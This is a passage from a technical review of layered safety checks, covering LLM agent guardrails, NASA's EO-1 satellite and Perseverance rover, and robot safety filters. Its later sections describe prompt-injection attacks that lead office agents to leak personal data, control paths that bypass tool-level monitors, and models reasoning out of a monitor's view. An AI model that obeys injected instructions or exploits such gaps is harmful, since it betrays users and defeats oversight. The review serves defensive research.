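ToolSafe stopped most attacks but also blocked much of the legitimate work by two of the three agents. These figures come from a rival team, so they may understate what ToolSafe can do. Still, TRIAD's results suggest that good feedback on single steps can provide some of the help with recovery that Soteria gets from a verified plan.

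In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested whether checking each call works better when the agent also revises its plan after a blocked call. They ran four models on 400 scenarios under each of several conditions. The share of runs with an unsafe call was 10.6% without a guardrail, 7.7% when an evaluator checked each call, and 7.1% when blocked calls also went back to the agent for a new plan. The last two figures did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.614).

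This is weak evidence against plan checks. RAIL Guard requested a new plan only after blocking a call, and never verified a whole plan in advance. The agents also attempted only 31 revisions in 1,600 runs, so even perfect revisions could hardly have changed the overall rate. The evidence is clearer that the evaluator missed many dangerous calls. In system administration, 16.5% of runs were still unsafe with both measures, down from 21.5%.

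### What happens below the tool call

One tool call may trigger many operations. For example, a single shell command can delete a folder, start a program and open a network connection. A rule that looks for a forbidden command in the text may miss it if the agent builds the command from variables.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) rewrites disguised commands in plain form before testing them against 170 rules. The system made the right decision in 95% of Yang's 300 test scenarios and for about 93% of the disguised commands in a second set. Yang had updated the rules before the second test, so the 93% figure may not hold for new disguises. Rewriting also can't reveal what isn't in the command. If the office assistant runs a script called report.py, the call contains the script's name, but the instructions to upload a customer's record may be inside the file.

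Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure which actions a control can check at all. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections, scheduled jobs, and background programs that keep running after the call has ended. They then worked out which paths a control could check from different positions:

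| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to tool servers on the web | 1 | Content of the request |
| Gateway to all tool servers | 3 | Content of the request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool, arguments and conversation |
| Operating system kernel | Up to 14 | Files, network addresses and processes |

Five of the paths, including scheduled jobs and background programs, bypass every control above the kernel, so a second control there can't cover them.

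Most of the table comes from analysis of the designs. Toyoda and colleagues measured only four of the 15 paths, using 15 test actions and a separate sensor in the kernel to record what happened. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections directly.

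By contrast, ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Between them, the two set-ups covered 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. The remaining action was a type of network message that ActPlane did not intercept. An action counts as checked if it passed through a point where a rule could apply, whether or not the control made the right decision.

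Like a robot's motor commands, the kernel's records are precise but carry little meaning. A control at the kernel level can detect that a process opened a file and then connected to an outside address, but not which tool call caused this or whether the user asked for it. Developers could enforce the record rule despite this by blocking all network connections except those made through the mail tool, and then checking calls to that tool.

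### Cost, delay and false blocks

On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, which made it 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive as an unguarded agent with the same model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cost 17% to 73% as much as the unguarded agent on them. He and colleagues attribute the savings to fewer wasted steps.

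Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each conversation turn, depending on the model. With every model, it took less than 8 seconds in 99% of turns. Soteria's call monitor took almost no time because it only compares the log with fixed rules. AgentTrust's rules typically take a few milliseconds. Guards like ToolSafe are slower because they run another language model before every call.

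Language models can judge cases that no rule covers, but some of them raise many false alarms. On one of ToolSafe's test sets, GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. ToolSafe's own guard flagged about 7% of the safe calls and caught 89% of the unsafe ones. Even at a 7% rate, an agent that makes ten safe calls has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. RAIL Guard reported a false-positive rate of only 2.2% for its call checks, but those checks missed most unsafe calls.

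The damage from wrongly blocking a safe action depends on when the block happens and what the agent can do next. If CaMeLoT rejects a safe plan, the agent usually has to plan again, but it has not yet changed anything. If a monitor wrongly blocks the second half of a rebooking, the customer may already have lost the original flight.

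## Does enforcing the same constraint at every level work?

Repeating a check at several levels helps most when each level can fail for a different reason. If all the checks rely on the same incorrect information, they miss the same hazards. Each extra check can also block a safe action. NASA's Earth Observing One satellite is a good test case because its engineers published a list of their safeguards and an account of what went wrong.

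### Three layers on a satellite

In January 2004, the satellite began to choose some of its own observations. For example, if its software found fresh lava in a photograph of a volcano, the satellite could schedule another picture without waiting for instructions. Operators could contact it only about eight times a day, so the software had to be safe without supervision.

*Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes three layers of satellite control software, in which each lower layer checked the output of the one above. A planner called CASPER worked over tens of minutes and scheduled activities such as taking an image. An executive called SCL worked over several seconds and expanded each activity into commands. The flight software carried out the commands and could reject any that would endanger the satellite, whether they came from SCL or from the ground.

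The layers had different information. CASPER predicted the satellite's state over several orbits. SCL received new readings four times a second but generally had no model of the future. SCL checked a command's preconditions before sending it, confirmed that the flight software had received it, and later checked whether the command had produced the expected effect.

To decide where to put safeguards, specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems listed the ways the new software could damage it. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard in ground operations and in each of the three layers, and built every one that took reasonable effort. Two of the hazards were an instrument that overheats and an instrument exposed to the sun:

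| Level | Instrument stays on too long and overheats | Instrument exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command within the time limit | Check which way the satellite points while the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if it has been on too long | Refuse to start a turn if the covers are open |
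| Flight software | Shut down the instrument if it has been on too long | Put the satellite in safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The time limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion, an instrument that records many wavelengths of light, and 60 minutes for the Advanced Land Imager (ALI).

The flight software could have enforced both rules alone, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that its protection was not foolproof. It could also interrupt the satellite's work by putting it into safe mode, in which the satellite stabilizes itself and waits for engineers on the ground to assess it. If CASPER schedules the turn for a time when the covers are closed, the satellite avoids the danger and keeps taking pictures.

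The safeguards against overheating were more than four copies of one check because the flight software also monitored Hyperion's temperature. Suppose the instrument ran hot and could safely stay on for only 17 minutes. Every check based on the 19-minute limit would pass a plan that kept it on for 18, but the temperature check could still catch the problem. The safeguards against the sun were probably less independent. SCL took its readings from the flight software's data stream, so a sensor that wrongly reported a closed cover could have caused both layers to fail.

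### The anomalies of 2004 and 2005

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail. Each began when a software bug, a wrong rule or an outdated reading made normal operations look like a fault. The satellite itself was not in danger in any of them.

On 1 April 2004, the satellite photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. Its software was then supposed to extract the image data, classify the scene into snow, water, ice and land, and look for clouds an hour later. The extraction worked, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL record it as a failure. Both analyses required a successful extraction, so CASPER removed the cloud analysis from the schedule. CASPER had already committed the classification to SCL and could not withdraw it, but SCL checked the precondition and blocked the classification.

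*MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) explains this kind of commitment in a later spacecraft planner that inherited it from CASPER. The planner runs at regular intervals. At the start of each cycle, it hands the executive every task due to begin within a "commit window". The window must be at least as long as the interval, or a task could fall due before the planner had another chance to send it. The planner can't change a task after handing it over, because the executive may already have started it. If the planner runs every ten minutes and a problem appears two minutes before a task, only the executive can stop the task, so even a planner with a perfect model would need a faster check below it.

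The Prudhoe Bay case shows that this arrangement worked as designed, but the check blocked an analysis that would have been fine.

On 15 July 2004, the satellite was due to send its stored images to a ground station and then clear its recorder. SCL had a rule that the transceiver could not be switched on unless its voltage and current were at the right levels. Those readings are valid only after the transceiver is on, so SCL blocked the transmission and operators had to start it manually. Testing had missed the mistake because the test equipment had no transceiver, and the simulator always supplied the readings of one that was already on. The engineers removed the rule.

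Another SCL rule allowed the satellite to clear the recorder only after a successful transmission, so that day SCL rejected the command to delete the images. Without this rule, the mission could have lost its data because of the mistaken block.

On 31 January 2005, the satellite failed to begin a scheduled ground contact. Several hours earlier, operators had made an unscheduled contact and switched on the transceiver. CASPER's model did not allow switching the transceiver to a state it was already in. The next contact included a step to switch it on, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators soon switched the transceiver off again, but CASPER did not restore the contact because of the risk of adding it too close to its start time. The engineers decided that the constraint was unnecessary for safety and removed it.

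On 26 February 2005, the satellite imaged a site in Peru and closed the ALI's cover. The processor was so busy that SCL did not register the change in time and sent the command again. This was harmless because the cover was already closed. But resending a payment that only appears to have failed could charge a customer twice.

Two of the four fixes therefore removed a constraint. For the other two anomalies, Tran and colleagues suggest using more than one reading to decide whether a command has worked.

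The satellite's long-term record is good. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, counts over 3,000 autonomous image acquisitions between the end of formal validation in May 2004 and August 2005, and attributes savings of about $1 million a year to the software. Troesch and colleagues say the software flew for more than 12 years. This record shows that a layered design can run a spacecraft for a long time, but not how much each layer contributed, because it includes no comparison with a design with fewer layers.

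### How much another check adds

Suppose each check misses 10% of hazards and wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, and an action goes ahead only if every check allows it. If three checks make their mistakes independently, the share of hazards they all miss is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose the checks share a model of the satellite, and this model is wrong in 5% of hazardous cases. All three checks miss those cases. In the other 95%, they make independent mistakes as before, so the total share they miss is:

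0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

A safe action goes ahead only if all three checks correctly allow it. If their false alarms are independent, the share of safe actions they block is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%

The same calculations for different numbers of checks give:

| Number of checks | Hazards missed, independent checks | Hazards missed, shared model | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
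| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

When the checks share a model, the fourth prevents almost no additional hazards and blocks about 2% more of the safe actions. Halving the model's error rate to 2.5% would help much more, because three checks would then miss 2.6% of hazards with no additional false blocks.

False blocks matter more when hazards are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous and the checks make independent errors. One check stops 9 of the dangerous actions and about 20 safe ones, while three checks stop almost all 10 dangerous actions and about 58 safe ones. The two extra checks prevent one more dangerous action and block 38 more safe ones. That could be a good trade for a satellite mission that cost over $100 million, if it means missing 38 pictures, but a bad one for an office assistant.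 Because most of the blocked actions are safe, engineers who investigate them may find mostly false alarms even when the checks are valuable.

A shared model can also reduce false blocks. If all three checks wrongly block exactly the same safe actions, the total false-block rate stays at 2%. But a shared model makes the levels more likely to miss the same hazards.

The satellite's engineers enforced some of the same constraints in both CASPER and SCL. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, explain that software translated certain constraints in CASPER's model directly into checks for SCL. In one of their examples, a calibration of Hyperion, a comment in CASPER's model says that the instrument's cover must be open, but the rule below it requires "closed". The generated check for SCL has the same comment and also requires "closed", so either the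 comment or the rule must be wrong. This may be only a slip in the published example, but it illustrates how generated checks copy any error in the original rule.

For ground tests, the team also built a more independent check, a safety monitor that read the commands the software issued and used its own state machines to look for violations. Its developers worked without knowledge of CASPER's or SCL's models, so the monitor could catch an error that those two shared. However, its constraints came from the same safety review, so it would have missed any hazard the reviewers had overlooked.

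Using two readings, as Tran and colleagues suggest, can reduce false alarms but increase missed failures, the opposite of adding a check. Hyperion's cover had one reading for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened. Suppose each reading wrongly indicates a failure 2% of the time, and SCL reports a failure only when both do. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.04%. But if each reading misses 10% of real failures, SCL misses 19%, because a miss by either reading prevents a report. This rule is sensible when a false alarm loses a picture and a missed failure is harmless, but it is a poor choice for a cover that protects an instrument from the sun.

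### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

Checks on NASA's Perseverance rover rely on more varied information. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers plan each drive in advance. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Anthropic's Claude generated. These were the first drives on another planet that an AI model planned.

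Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. As Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes, it built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticized and revised its own work. Several other checks had access to different information:

| Check | Information |
|---|---|
| Human rover drivers | Claude's route and images taken from the ground |
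| Digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover | The drive commands, with predictions for over 500,000 variables |
| Onboard navigation | The shape of the terrain ahead and the zones where the rover may drive |

JPL's announcement says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but people made some changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that human drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive, using images from the rover. Another review by Claude might not have found the ripples, because it would have used the same orbital images.

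The onboard navigation system could steer around obstacles between the waypoints, but only inside "keep-in zones". These zones turn a planning decision into a limit that the lower level can enforce. The onboard system scans the ground up to 15 metres ahead (Oxford, 2025, *Perseverance rover cleared for long distance Mars exploration*). It can therefore detect a rock too small to show in the orbital images, but it can't tell whether the route leads to a dead end 100 metres away.

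Two successful drives are too few to show how often these checks would catch a dangerous route. Perseverance's longer record includes both useful and mistaken blocks. On the mission's 374th Martian day, a fault stopped the drill and left the robotic arm in front of the rover. The next morning's plan still included firing a laser at a rock that the arm now obstructed. NASA explains that an onboard collision check prevented the firing. The plan had been reasonable when people wrote it, but only a check on Mars could account for what had happened since.

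Checks at different levels can still miss the same hazard. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, point out that the onboard navigation evaluates the shape of the ground, which does not fully show how much the wheels will slip. Human planners can make a similar mistake. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, describe a hill that the team expected to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was loose, and many drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much.

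The rover detected the slip by comparing how far its wheels should have moved it with how far its cameras showed it had moved. This check worked because it measured the result of driving instead of judging the ground by its appearance, but it can only detect slip once the rover has started slipping. Chiu and colleagues trained a model on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving to predict slip from images, but so far they have tested it in a planner only on a similar rover on Earth.

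Perseverance's checks have also stopped legitimate work. Its navigation software originally did not allow driving on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024, steeper slopes and dense rocks made autonomous driving impossible. Engineers later changed the software and relaxed some limits after simulations showed that this would not harm its overall performance.

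On another stretch, the ground was so featureless that the cameras could not track the rover's movement, which caused faults that ended two drives. For the next drive, the team disabled the standard fault response and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. The rover was designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there was firm, so the looser check still covered the danger of getting stuck. Loosening a troublesome rule in this way is safer than deleting it without asking which hazard it was meant to prevent.

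### Layered guardrails for foundation models

A foundation model is a large model, such as an LLM, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) propose controlling such models the way roboticists control robots. High-level rules would forbid certain goals or sequences of tasks, and lower-level rules would limit individual outputs. They also propose look-ahead checks and a simple fallback behaviour for when the main model can't be trusted.

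In one system, a base model proposes a reply and a separate observer scores it against a set of rules. The observer can release the reply, ask for a new one or use a prepared alternative. Each rule has an adjustable tolerance. A rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when a user is frustrated. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the tolerance is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.01. A wider tolerance blocks fewer good replies but lets through more bad ones.

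Ramnauth and colleagues used two levels of observers in a robot that helped upset children calm down at school. Each activity, such as a breathing exercise or drawing, had an observer that controlled the robot's words and timing. A higher-level observer decided whether to start, stop or change the activity. If a session went badly, developers could tell whether the robot had chosen the wrong activity or carried out the right one poorly.

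This arrangement gives each level its own job, whereas the satellite also repeated the same constraint at several levels. Suppose the higher-level observer starts a conversation with a child who needs silence. The lower-level observer can keep the conversation short and gentle, but it has no rules about whether to have one. SCL, by contrast, checked an activity's preconditions again before starting it. A similar check in the school robot could catch some of the higher-level observer's mistakes.

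A second check would help less if both observers relied on the same judgement of the child's mood. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that when a system can't reliably detect emotions or social context, its rules may fail without anyone noticing. The satellite's engineers could back up a time limit with a temperature reading, but a child's distress is much harder to measure.

Separate sensors can help with simpler questions. In another of the team's projects, a robot gave social-skills training to autistic adults at home. It used a camera to count the people in the room and a sound classifier to distinguish live conversation from television. The robot skipped a session if it detected several people and the sound suggested they were talking. Requiring both signals prevents some needless cancellations, but if either sensor is wrong, the robot may interrupt a conversation.

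The consequences of a false block also differ between systems. Cichy and colleagues considered a missed observation unfortunate but tolerable, so the satellite could be cautious. In a school, every rejected reply adds delay, and a delayed reply can seem dismissive and make a child more upset. Silence is sometimes the best response, but a conversational system can also do harm by failing to reply, much like a robot whose filter leaves it stuck.

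After a block, SCL could delay or retry a command, and CASPER could replan. Software agents with a verified plan could also often find another way forward. The observer by Ramnauth and colleagues can send the base model an explanation of the problem and request a new reply, up to a limited number of attempts.

The evidence for the proposal is much weaker than the satellite's record. Ramnauth and colleagues present their deployments as demonstrations and agree that these do not prove the observer outperforms other methods. The satellite also had engineers who investigated its warnings and corrected its models. Developers of layered guardrails could do the same by recording which rule blocked each reply and what information it used, which would help them find rules that block too much. To find harmful replies that every layer allowed, they would also need people to review some conversations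 in which no check raised an alarm.

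## What can be enforced when the agent has no readable plan?

A plan check works only if people or software can read the plan and the agent follows it. Some robots have no readable plan because a single neural network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Software agents built on LLMs can usually write a plan, but they may then do something else, or make an important decision without writing it down. Developers can still constrain both kinds of agent, mostly through their training, their actions and the effects of those actions.

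### Robots without a written plan

When a person tells a robot controlled by a VLA model to put the tea on the table, a safety check can examine the instruction and each short sequence of motor commands, but there is no list of steps or intended route between them to check.

The usual training doesn't give the model an explicit rule either. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers first train the model on images and text, then train it to copy recorded robot actions, some of which come from people steering robots by remote control. If the people in the recordings always moved cups around laptops rather than over them, the model may learn to do the same, but engineers can't find the spill rule by inspecting the network.

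### Training the model to avoid violations

One remedy is more training, with a cost for unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, first provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviours, then use reinforcement learning to make them rarer. The training problem has this form:

maximize reward(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ d

Here π is the robot's policy, reward(π) is its expected reward for the task, cost(π) is its expected total cost from safety violations in an episode, and d is the limit on that cost. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on violations and train the policy to maximize:

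reward(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d)

The training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

SafeVLA tested the method on long household tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects. Compared with FLaRe, the best earlier method, the method reduced the total cost of violations by 83.58%, leaving about a sixth of it, and raised the task success rate by 3.85%.

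A limit on the average cost can also permit rare disasters. If the limit d is 1, a robot that has 99 episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 100 is within it. The *SafeVLA* project page reports a cost of 2.20 in extreme failures, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that penalizing violations leaves some violations in place and makes some robots too cautious. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. While it can, training rewards progress on the task. Near unsafe states, training rewards recovery instead, so the robot doesn't learn to accept a violation in return for faster progress. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Camera images don't come with a safety label for each step, so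 a vision-language model scores them against a written rubric. If that model misses a hazard, the robot may not learn to avoid it.

Reinforcement learning also requires mistakes, which are dangerous on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids much of this danger by using a world model that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions. The policy can then learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones, though it may also learn from collisions the model predicts wrongly.

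Like ITES, these methods make violations rarer but don't block an unsafe command at run time.

### Filters inside a learned model

The filters described earlier need a formula for the safe set, such as the distance that would remain after braking. Some failures are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to express in a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills the contents of a bag. It proposes a latent safety filter, which works on the latent state, a world model's compressed internal description of the scene.

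The world model has an encoder, which turns camera images into a latent state z, and a dynamics model f, which predicts the next latent state after an action a. A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the contents have spilled. The filter also needs to know whether a spill has become unavoidable. In simplified form, it learns a value V that satisfies:

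V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)))

V(z) is negative if the failure has already happened or if every available action leads to a state with a negative value. The shield that marks lost states near a staircase uses the same reasoning, but here a learned description of the scene replaces the grid.

Suppose the robot is lifting an open bag and ℓ(z) is 0.6, so nothing has spilled. Lifting further would lead to a state with value −0.2, and lowering the bag to one with value 0.4. V(z) is then min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4. The robot can still prevent a spill, but not if it keeps lifting. The filter rejects the policy's command to lift and uses a second policy, trained to avoid failures, which lowers the bag.

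*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set the rule after training by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the method treats images from the world model's data as possible constraints, so the filter can adapt to a new constraint without being rebuilt.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a barrier function with an accurate model, because the encoder, the dynamics model and the value are all learned. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, such a filter can accept an action that leads to a failure, and it can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty one the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so it either stops the robot from turning the empty cup upside down or lets it tip out the full one. Training V further can't fix this, because its input doesn't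 show whether the cup is full.

The paper compares three designs that differ in where they use safety labels. Developers can add a classifier to a finished world model. This is simple, but the classifier can't recover anything the encoder has discarded. They can instead include the labels when they train the world model, which makes the latent state more likely to keep the relevant facts. Or they can train a separate encoder for safety and leave the world model unchanged.

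### Safety layers around the model

Developers can also add explicit constraints to a finished VLA model without retraining it. *VLSA* (2025) takes this approach because retraining is expensive and because it only penalizes unsafe actions instead of ruling them out.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English et al., 2026) applies constraints while the model is still generating its actions. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of cases and completed 81.6% of tasks, which was 6.3% and 19.8% better than methods that work on a single step. The gains were largest on long tasks. Task success improved more than collision avoidance, possibly because small corrections can gradually push a robot into situations unlike its training data, where its later actions become less reliable.

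Google DeepMind restores a readable level above the VLA model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a VLA model that controls the body. The reasoning model can refuse a dangerous step and bring the robot to a safe stop if a person comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test in which the model halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. The company has also released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognizes impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is unsure.

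Google DeepMind (2026), in its model card for the version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends a reasoning model for dangers that depend on meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms built into the hardware. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. It also warns that person detection is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", which is a good reason to keep a separate stop in the hardware.

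This arrangement makes the robot's choice of step readable, but not its movement. The VLA model still chooses the cup's path, so enforcing the spill rule requires a filter with information about cups and laptops.

### Software agents that depart from their plans

An agent's plan may be readable and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. The office assistant might write "read the complaint, look up the order, reply to the customer", then find an instruction hidden in the complaint and send the order details to someone else. It might also do this without recording any reason. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to better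 base models, so it will probably keep growing.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, provide a large set of unsafe runs by office agents. They built 328 cases from 76 ordinary tasks and placed a malicious instruction in each case, for example in an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. In one case, a logistics manager asks for a staff manual based on four policy files. The malicious instruction, to include employees' personal data, is in a fake memo from the personnel department.

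The team combined five LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and ran every combination once on every case. They added no defences of their own. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe, and in 4,344 of those the agent also finished the user's task. The unsafe total includes some attempts that the system blocked, so it is not a count of actual harm.

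Zhou and colleagues then sorted the evidence from the unsafe runs into seven checkpoints, such as planning, tool execution and delivery of the result. In 1,198 of the unsafe runs (26.86%), they found evidence of problems both in planning and in how the agent assessed the source and authority of an instruction. In 880 of these (about 20% of all unsafe runs), they also found evidence in tool calls, outside communication or the delivered result.

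We can't tell from these figures how many unsafe runs a plan check would have prevented. The planning checkpoint covers any point where the agent selects, revises or orders its goals and actions, whether or not it wrote a plan. A program assigned the labels after each run using fixed rules, and nobody checked them blind. In the main analysis, the rules also used information about how the team had designed each case. Every unsafe run in the unauthorized-access cases therefore has a planning label, compared with 18% in the cases about exploring internal systems.

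The 26.86% comes from a stricter version that excludes evidence based only on the case design and relies on keyword matches in the records. But a keyword in a record made after the run doesn't prove that a readable plan contained the harmful step beforehand. Some runs without the label may also have had a plainly dangerous plan. To measure the value of a plan check, researchers would need to save each plan before the agent acted on it, run the check, and compare the verdict with what the agent did.

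The benchmark is more informative about checks on finished work. In the main version of the analysis, 810 unsafe runs completed the task with no evidence of a problem in the delivered result, but 649 of them left evidence in the tool calls, outside communication or changes to stored data. A manager who reviewed only the finished manual could have missed the problems in those runs.

### A binding plan or checks on actions

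If an agent might ignore its plan, developers can have a separate program carry out the plan and refuse any call that isn't in it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. The model's unwritten reasoning then can't add a call. This makes the agent's behaviour match its plan much more closely, but the plan may not specify what each call contains. If a step is "write a reply to the customer", an LLM may fill in the text later and include another customer's record.

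The main drawback of binding an agent to a verified plan is lost flexibility, which is why Soteria normally lets its agent depart from the plan. If an order number turns out to be wrong, for example, a bound agent has to stop, write a new plan and wait for another check. For work such as debugging, where each step depends on the last result, the plan must either cover a great many possibilities or contain a step as vague as "fix the error", which constrains the agent very little.

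Enforceable constraints take away more of a robot's abilities. Engineers can constrain a robot's movement by giving it an exact path and a controller with a tracking error bound. But then the VLA model no longer chooses the movement, and the robot loses much of the model's skill. Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal plastic bags, and it would be very hard to write out every finger position for these tasks in advance. A less restrictive option is to let the model move the robot freely within a set region, like Perseverance's keep-in zones. This limits where the hand goes, but not how hard it grips.

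Checks on actions and effects work without a plan, and they also cover agents whose actions differ from their plans. However, someone has to specify which effects are harmful. The AgentS4D team could write tests for each case because they had designed the attack and knew which invented personal details to look for in the manual, whereas a company's monitor has to detect attacks that nobody has described in advance.

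AgentS4D's tests also ran after the agent had finished. To prevent a leak, a monitor has to check the message before the agent sends it, when there is less evidence about its consequences. The monitor may also need to hold messages until someone has reviewed them, which delays legitimate replies.

Action checks are the more important of the two for an agent that can ignore its plan. A binding plan is most worthwhile for routine tasks, such as paying an invoice, where the steps are known and mistakes are serious and hard to undo.

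Developers can also require a plan for only part of the task. The office assistant could search and read files freely, with a monitor checking each call, but it would need a short plan that fixes the recipient and the files it may quote before it could send mail. The assistant would keep most of its flexibility, and the extra planning would delay only its outgoing mail. This works only if the assistant has no other way to send data out.
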